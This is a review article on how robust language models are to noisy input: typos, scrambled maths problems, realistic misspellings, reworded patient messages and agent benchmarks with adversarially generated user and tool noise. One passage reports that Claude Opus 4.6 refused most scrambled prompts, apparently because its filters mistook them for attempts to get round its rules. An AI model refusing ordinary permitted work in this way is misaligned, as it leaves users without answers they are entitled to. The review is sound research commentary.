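Decoding a problem at length may also make it harder to solve. When the researchers gave models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt, every open-weight model became less accurate on the last one. In the middle and later layers of the models they examined, 10 to 16.5% of the attention still went to the earlier problems. They attribute the drop in accuracy to this, but they measured only where attention went, and Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that attention on seemingly useless tokens can be harmless or even necessary.

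Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, almost as much as the worst model's, but for a different reason. Golikov and colleagues found that it refused most of the prompts with rearranged characters, and they counted each refusal as a failure. They suspect, but did not test, that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its rules.

Counting refusals and unreadable replies as errors reflects what users get, but a benchmark should also report the number of refusals. Golikov and colleagues' chart shades refusals and failed answers the same way, so it can't show how well Claude reads scrambled text.

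### Why the results for frontier models differ

The next table compares the commercial models. All of them were released before mid-2026, so their scores are a poor guide to the newest systems.

| Model and reasoning setting | Source | Damage and task | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Romanou and colleagues | Typos, 50% chance per word, six multiple-choice tests | 4.3 points |
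| GPT-5, minimal | Romanou and colleagues | The same | 9.3 points |
| GPT-4o | Zhu and colleagues | Wrong keys in 10% of words, four reasoning tests | 8.0 points |
| GPT-5.4, none | Zhu and colleagues | The same | 9.3 points |
| GPT-5.4, high | Zhu and colleagues | The same | 14.7 points |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | Golikov and colleagues | 13 transformations of AIME problems | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Golikov and colleagues | The same | 8% |
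| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | Golikov and colleagues | The same | 52%, mainly refusals |

GPT-5.4 appears among both the most robust and the least robust models, and differences in the kind of damage probably explain most of this. A model that follows the decoding rule for a scrambled AIME problem recovers every character of the original, while a typo can remove information that no rule will restore. The scrambled problem is therefore easier than the one with typos for a model that can decode it, even though it looks far worse to a person.

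Corruption severities are hard to compare across studies. Brittlebench gave each word a 50% chance of a typo and Zhu and colleagues damaged one word in ten, yet GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning each lost 9.3 points. The studies used different models and tests, and Brittlebench protected mathematical expressions from typos, but these differences don't fully explain why damaging five times as many words didn't lower scores further.

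Sample size matters most for Zhu and colleagues' claim that reasoning makes a model more fragile. They base it on GPT-5.4, which lost 14.7 points to wrong keys with high reasoning effort and 9.3 without reasoning. Each figure comes from 100 questions in each of four tests. By a rough calculation, the 5.4-point difference is only about twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. The model also lost more to swaps with high reasoning effort (8.7 points) than without reasoning (5.0).

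A model can lose more accuracy to corruption and still do better on corrupted text, as GPT-4o did on GSM8K when it used step-by-step reasoning. Without reasoning, it scored 42% on clean questions and 40% after swaps, a loss of 2 points. With reasoning, it scored 90% and 70%, a loss of 20 points.

Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on a far larger sample of 83,870 questions, some clean and some with typos, extra spaces or missing small words. These errors lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.4 points, a statistically significant difference but too small for a user to notice.

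They also had GPT-5 grade the written reasoning, and its grades were about two points out of 100 lower for damaged questions. Reasoning that led to correct answers tended to get higher grades, which they take as a sign that reasoning helps only when the damage hasn't spoiled it. However, GPT-5 was given the correct answers, so it may have given lower grades to reasoning that led to different ones.

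The two results on reasoning come from different models, so both could be right. To find out, researchers could run GPT-5.4 at each reasoning setting on the same few thousand damaged questions, leaving the numbers intact and counting refusals separately.

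## Tests closer to real use: human errors, patient messages and agents

A corrupted test set predicts how a deployed system will perform only if its errors resemble the ones users make. Swapping letters at random builds in assumptions about which mistakes people make, how often, and in which words. Image researchers disagreed over a similar question when they compared artificial damage with natural shifts, and Belinkov and Bisk had already used people's recorded misspellings in translation tests. Two studies from 2025 test newer models on more realistic errors, one by taking them from Wikipedia's edit history and the other by imitating how people type.

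### Errors copied from Wikipedia

For *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) built WikiTypo, a collection of over 40,000 errors in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish. When a Wikipedia edit replaced a word with another that differed by one letter, they recorded the old word as a misspelling of the new one.

The one-letter rule excludes slips such as "teh" for "the", because swapping two letters usually counts as two edits. It also lets in grammatical errors. One published example changes "Je veux écouter" ("I want to listen") to "Je veut écouter", where "veut" is a correctly spelled verb form that belongs with "he" or "she". People do make this mistake, but a spell checker that looks at one word at a time would not flag it.

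Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues set their program to replace 20% of the words in each text, up to four words. With the Wikipedia errors, it replaced only 9 to 15%. They tested nine older multilingual models, with 179 million to 13 billion parameters, after training each one further for the task.

| Task | Source of errors | Smallest average loss | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | Wikipedia | 4.4 points (mT5-13B) | 6.5 points (mBERT) |
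| Sorting requests to a voice assistant | Wikipedia | 0.3 points (mT5-3B) | 0.9 points (mT5-300M) |
| Finding names in a text | Simulated keyboard errors | 1.9 points (mT5-13B) | 8.3 points (BLOOM-7B) |

Averaged over tasks and languages, the losses ranged from 2.3 points for mT5-13B to 4.3 for BLOOM-7B. However, the name-finding task used simulated errors, because Wikipedia's edits contain few misspelled names. BLOOM ranks last because of that task, and on a simple average of the other two it ranks fourth of the nine models.

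The mT5 models' good result on names is also less impressive than it looks. The largest model lost half as many points as mBERT, but its clean score was only half as high (45.2 against 90.2), so both lost about 4% of their clean scores.

Scores on the sentence task usually fell most in English. For example, mBERT lost 10.6 points in English and 3.0 in Hindi. But the program replaced 14% of the English words and only 9% of the Hindi ones, and about twice as many of the errors were in verbs in English as in German, Spanish or French. The difference between languages may therefore come more from the collection of errors than from the models.

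### Errors that imitate typing

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that uses the keyboard layouts of 12 languages to imitate typing errors. It replaces a letter with its neighbour on the same row, adds a neighbouring letter, drops a letter, or swaps two letters. It swaps letters only if a typist would use different hands for them, because swaps often happen when one hand gets ahead of the other.

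MulTypo never changes the first letter of a word, where typing errors are rare. The chance that it picks a word is proportional to the square root of the word's length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get an error as a four-letter one. It also skips numbers, in digits or words, which avoids the changed answers that complicated Zhu and colleagues' results on school mathematics.

To check whether the errors look natural, Zhao and colleagues showed at least 15 people per language 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a program that ignores the keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, and 4.8 of the others. The difference was statistically significant in every language except Arabic. People found a third of MulTypo's English sentences unnatural, perhaps because some had errors in 40 or 70% of their words.

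The main experiment covered 18 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. At an error rate of 10%, the versions trained to follow instructions lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their average score on clean text. Larger models lost a smaller share in the Gemma and OLMo families, but not in the Qwen family.

Zhao and colleagues also compared three sources of errors on one small model, Gemma-3-4B, in English, German, French and Hindi. The table gives its scores at the lowest and highest error rates.

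| Task | Random, 10% | Wikipedia, 10% | MulTypo, 10% | Random, 70% | Wikipedia, 70% | MulTypo, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| General knowledge | 35.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 30.6 | 30.5 | 31.3 |
| School mathematics | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Translation | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.4 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

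They write that MulTypo's errors are generally between Wikipedia errors and random ones in how much harm they do, but their scores don't show this. In the 15 comparisons, including those at the 40% rate, the model did best with MulTypo's errors 12 times, and it did worse with Wikipedia errors than with random ones seven times.

One reason they suggest is that models have already seen many human typing errors in their training text. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why real human errors from Wikipedia often did more harm than imitations. Some of those errors replace one valid word with another, which can change the meaning. The large gap in mathematics at the 70% rate may also have a simpler explanation, which is that MulTypo protects numbers and the other two methods may not have.

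Scores fell as the error rate rose, whether the errors were realistic or random, so the main conclusion still holds. The size of the drop, however, could depend on the type of error. At the 10% rate, random errors lowered the model's mathematics score by nearly seven points more than MulTypo's errors did, while in translation the two had almost the same effect. These results also differ from those of 2017 to 2021, when human misspellings often appeared more harmful than random errors.

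The two studies found different effects on English. It lost the most of any language in the Wikipedia study, but with MulTypo, putting errors in a tenth of the words raised the Gemma models' scores by 2.0% in English and lowered them by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. MulTypo is the fairer comparison because it used the same error rate for every language. However, the Qwen models lost a larger share of their score in English (5.6%) than in French, German, Russian or Arabic.

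Neither study measured how often people misspell words when they write to a language model. An error rate of one word in ten may be far too high for a careful writer and too low for someone typing on a moving bus. MulTypo also leaves out automatic correction on phones, which can turn a typo into a correctly spelled word that the user didn't mean.

### Patient messages

A patient who gets the wrong medical advice may stay at home with a serious illness. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change their medical advice when a patient's message changes in ways unrelated to the illness. It used 61 questions from cancer patients, with case summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. The models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

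Each model wrote a free-form reply to the patient. Llama-3-8B then recorded separate yes-or-no answers for whether the reply advised managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, and getting a test, referral or something similar.

Advice can also change between two replies to the same message. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore sent the unaltered messages again and measured how much more often the advice changed for altered ones. For example, if advice changed for 10% of repeated messages and 17% of altered ones, they would report a rise of 7 percentage points. The table gives these rises for advice on managing at home. The last column uses only messages that had a clinician's answer available.

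| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors in 3% of letters | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

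The study's figure of 7 to 9% includes shifts towards more care as well as less. The average shift towards less care was 4.6 percentage points across all the edits, including two that swapped or removed the patient's gender. For typing errors it was 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 2.6, so it could easily be zero.

The correct advice came from clinicians' replies to the original messages, which were available for 80% of the cancer questions and 60% of the Reddit ones. Scoring altered messages against those replies assumes that a clinician would have given the same advice in response to the altered message. That assumption is safe for capitals and extra spaces, and fairly safe for the typing errors, which affected only letters and so could not change a dose written in digits.

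Changing the tone of a message can change its meaning. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" sounds less certain than one who writes "I've developed a rash", and a doctor might reasonably ask another question before deciding. Gender can also matter, even though Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases about conditions such as ovarian cancer. In one of the remaining messages, a 55-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat asks when she would need medicine to prevent strokes. A widely used score for that decision has long included female sex as a risk factor.

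Overall accuracy on the patients' questions did not change, according to the paper's discussion, so other answers that became correct must have roughly offset the wrong shifts towards less care. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this shift, which matters because unnecessary visits and missed illnesses are not equally harmful.

Accuracy did fall in a separate test, in which the models diagnosed 1,333 cases from written descriptions or simulated conversations. It fell by about 7% on average, and by almost the same amount for every change. On the written descriptions, lower case and swapped gender each lowered accuracy by 7.7%. The losses from such different changes may share a cause unrelated to the wording, as may GPT-5's similarly even losses in Brittlebench.

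### Comparing models with physicians

Asking physicians is the obvious way to find out whether an altered message deserves different advice. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) pairs 28,800 model readings of original and altered cases with 7,200 human ones. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues collected 7,356 answers from ten physicians and compared them with answers from five models. They tested changes of tone and gender, but not typing errors or spacing.

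Three physicians read each original case, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. No physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. Colourful language lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model.

To rule out changes that altered the case itself, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of change, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B 14.2, while physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' stability is partly a result of how the researchers selected these cases. The models' losses are more informative because the selection didn't depend on the models' answers. Physicians also seem steadier on the full set,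 at least for gender, where their accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 points on any of the three questions.

The newer study found that models tended to recommend too much care, and more so after the changes, whereas the 2025 study found shifts towards too little. The two studies tested different models, and the newer one asked for direct yes-or-no answers, while the 2025 study extracted them from free-form replies. The direction of the error evidently depends on the model and the form of the question. Gourabathina and colleagues had warned in 2025 that their study showed that advice changes, not that it reliably changes in a particular direction.

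### Noise from users and tools

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a booking system. It can run into trouble even if the user types perfectly, because a tool may fail or return wrong information. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, tested 24 models with both kinds of trouble. They drew up their categories from logs of people using agents:

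- User noise covers vague or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details, changes of topic and attempts to test the agent's limits.
- Tool noise covers failed calls and results that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with irrelevant material.

They added this noise to τ²-bench and VitaBench, two existing tests in which an agent serves a simulated user. They also added tool noise to questions that require several searches.

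A language model, 𝒢, writes the noise according to a prompt, θ. Wang and colleagues adjusted the prompt to do as much harm as possible to a strong reference agent, *A*_ref, provided that the task could still be solved:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}},\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}\big(\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big)=1$$

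Here *x* is a user's message or a tool's result, and 𝓛_deg is the drop in the reference agent's performance. They found the most harmful prompt, θ*, and then used it for every model.

The researchers chose this noise by looking at how a model responded, so it is not a corruption in the strict sense. Like AdvGLUE's attacks, it will tend to overstate the harm from everyday noise. The researchers give OpenAI's o3 as an example of a reference agent and also tested it, though it held up better than most of the models. An average score on such noise also doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand a deliberate attacker.

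Wang and colleagues measure the share of tasks completed over four attempts. They also define a stricter score for an attempt τ with *T* steps, *s*₁ to *s*_T, on a task 𝒯:

$$\mathrm{SGA}(\tau;\mathcal{T})=\mathbb{I}_{\text{task}}(s_T;\mathcal{T})\cdot\prod_{i=1}^{T}\mathbb{I}_{\text{step}}(s_i,\mathcal{T})$$

Each term is 1 if the final outcome or step it scores is valid and 0 if not, so one bad step makes the whole score zero. This excludes lucky successes, but it also penalises an agent that accepts a false search result, detects the contradiction two steps later and still books the right hotel, which most users would count as a success.

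Noise lowered success by an average of 20.8%. This appears to be a relative loss, so a fall from 50% to 40% would count as 20%. Tool noise usually did more harm than user noise. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a model can often guess what a confused user meant but not what a broken tool would have returned. The most harmful tool problem was failed calls, and the most harmful user problem was contradictory instructions.

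They also report that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, were less robust than others in most of the settings they charted. They attribute this to the models treating noise as a meaningful clue and building an argument around it. The average success rates calculated here from the paper's results for each model support the finding only for search.

| Test | Noise | Other models, clean to noisy | Relative loss | Reasoning models, clean to noisy | Relative loss |
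|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Tool | 59% to 37% | 38% | 69% to 48% | 31% |
| τ²-bench | User | 59% to 52% | 13% | 69% to 62% | 10% |
| VitaBench | Tool | 39% to 29% | 26% | 45% to 36% | 20% |
| VitaBench | User | 39% to 31% | 21% | 45% to 37% | 17% |
| Search | Tool | 34% to 28% | 18% | 39% to 31% | 22% |

The two groups contain different models, so a fairer comparison uses one model in both modes. Tool noise on τ²-bench reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 71% to 48% without reasoning and from 73% to 57% with it. Reasoning models also completed more tasks under noise in every row of the table, which would matter most to someone choosing an agent.

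### When an error changes the next step

An agent's mistake can carry over into later steps, whereas a model that misreads one exam question can still answer the next one correctly. For example, an agent that misreads a date may search for flights on the wrong day, choose one and then book a hotel to match. If every step has a 2% chance of going wrong and the agent never recovers, it completes a 10-step task 82% of the time and a 50-step task only 36% of the time.

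But agents can recover from failed tool calls by retrying them. Suppose a task needs ten tool calls and each attempt fails 20% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that gives up after one failure finishes 11% of its tasks, while one that tries each call up to three times finishes 92%. A test of the model's answers to single questions would not show this difference.

Wang and colleagues found that, for most of the models they examined, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the start or end. They suggest that an agent is still cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, but they did not test this explanation.

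An agent can also ask the user to clarify a request. If a user writes "book a table for 4, no, 5 at 4", the sensible response may be to check the number of guests and the time. A benchmark with one saved answer per question would mark that response wrong. A simulated user can reply to it, but is usually a language model too, and its replies can vary from run to run.

The fixed-environment design is weaker for agents than for image classifiers. ImageNet-C gives every classifier the same corrupted images, but two agents that start with the same request may see different messages by the third step, because the simulated user and the tools respond to what each agent has done. AgentNoiseBench fixes the prompt for its noise generator, but not the text it generates for each agent. A benchmark builder could fix more, for example by saving the starting state and making the second call to a particular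 tool fail for every agent, but an agent that never calls that tool twice would still avoid the fault.

### Testing through a commercial interface

Many people use language models through a company's app, which adds parts that an outside tester can't see. The company may put its own instructions ahead of the user's message, for example to ask about unclear requests or to overlook spelling mistakes. It may also filter messages, as Golikov and colleagues suspected when Claude Opus 4.6 refused their scrambled problems. A score from the app therefore reflects the whole product, and may differ from the same model's score through the developer interface, where testers supply their own instructions.

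Companies can also update a product without announcing it. Suppose a tester measures 90% accuracy on clean questions in March and 86% on misspelled ones in May. The four-point loss could come from the misspellings or from an update in April. Sending the clean and misspelled questions on the same day, in random order, largely removes this problem, and repeating some clean questions at the end can help reveal a change during the test. Because the tester can't save a copy of the product, it may be impossible to repeat the result a year later.

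Because outputs vary, these tests need the same control that Gourabathina and colleagues used in 2025. Each question also needs a new conversation with any memory feature switched off. Otherwise, a model that has just seen the clean question could use it to work out what the misspelled one means.

None of these studies takes real users' errors from logs and measures their effects. AgentNoiseBench took its categories from logs, but a language model wrote the noise. A better study would take a sample of logged messages, have people correct the errors, and send both versions to the same model. This would be more reliable than comparing users who make many typing errors with users who make few, because the two groups may ask different questions. Researchers could then use the logs to count how often users noticed a bad reply and retyped the question.
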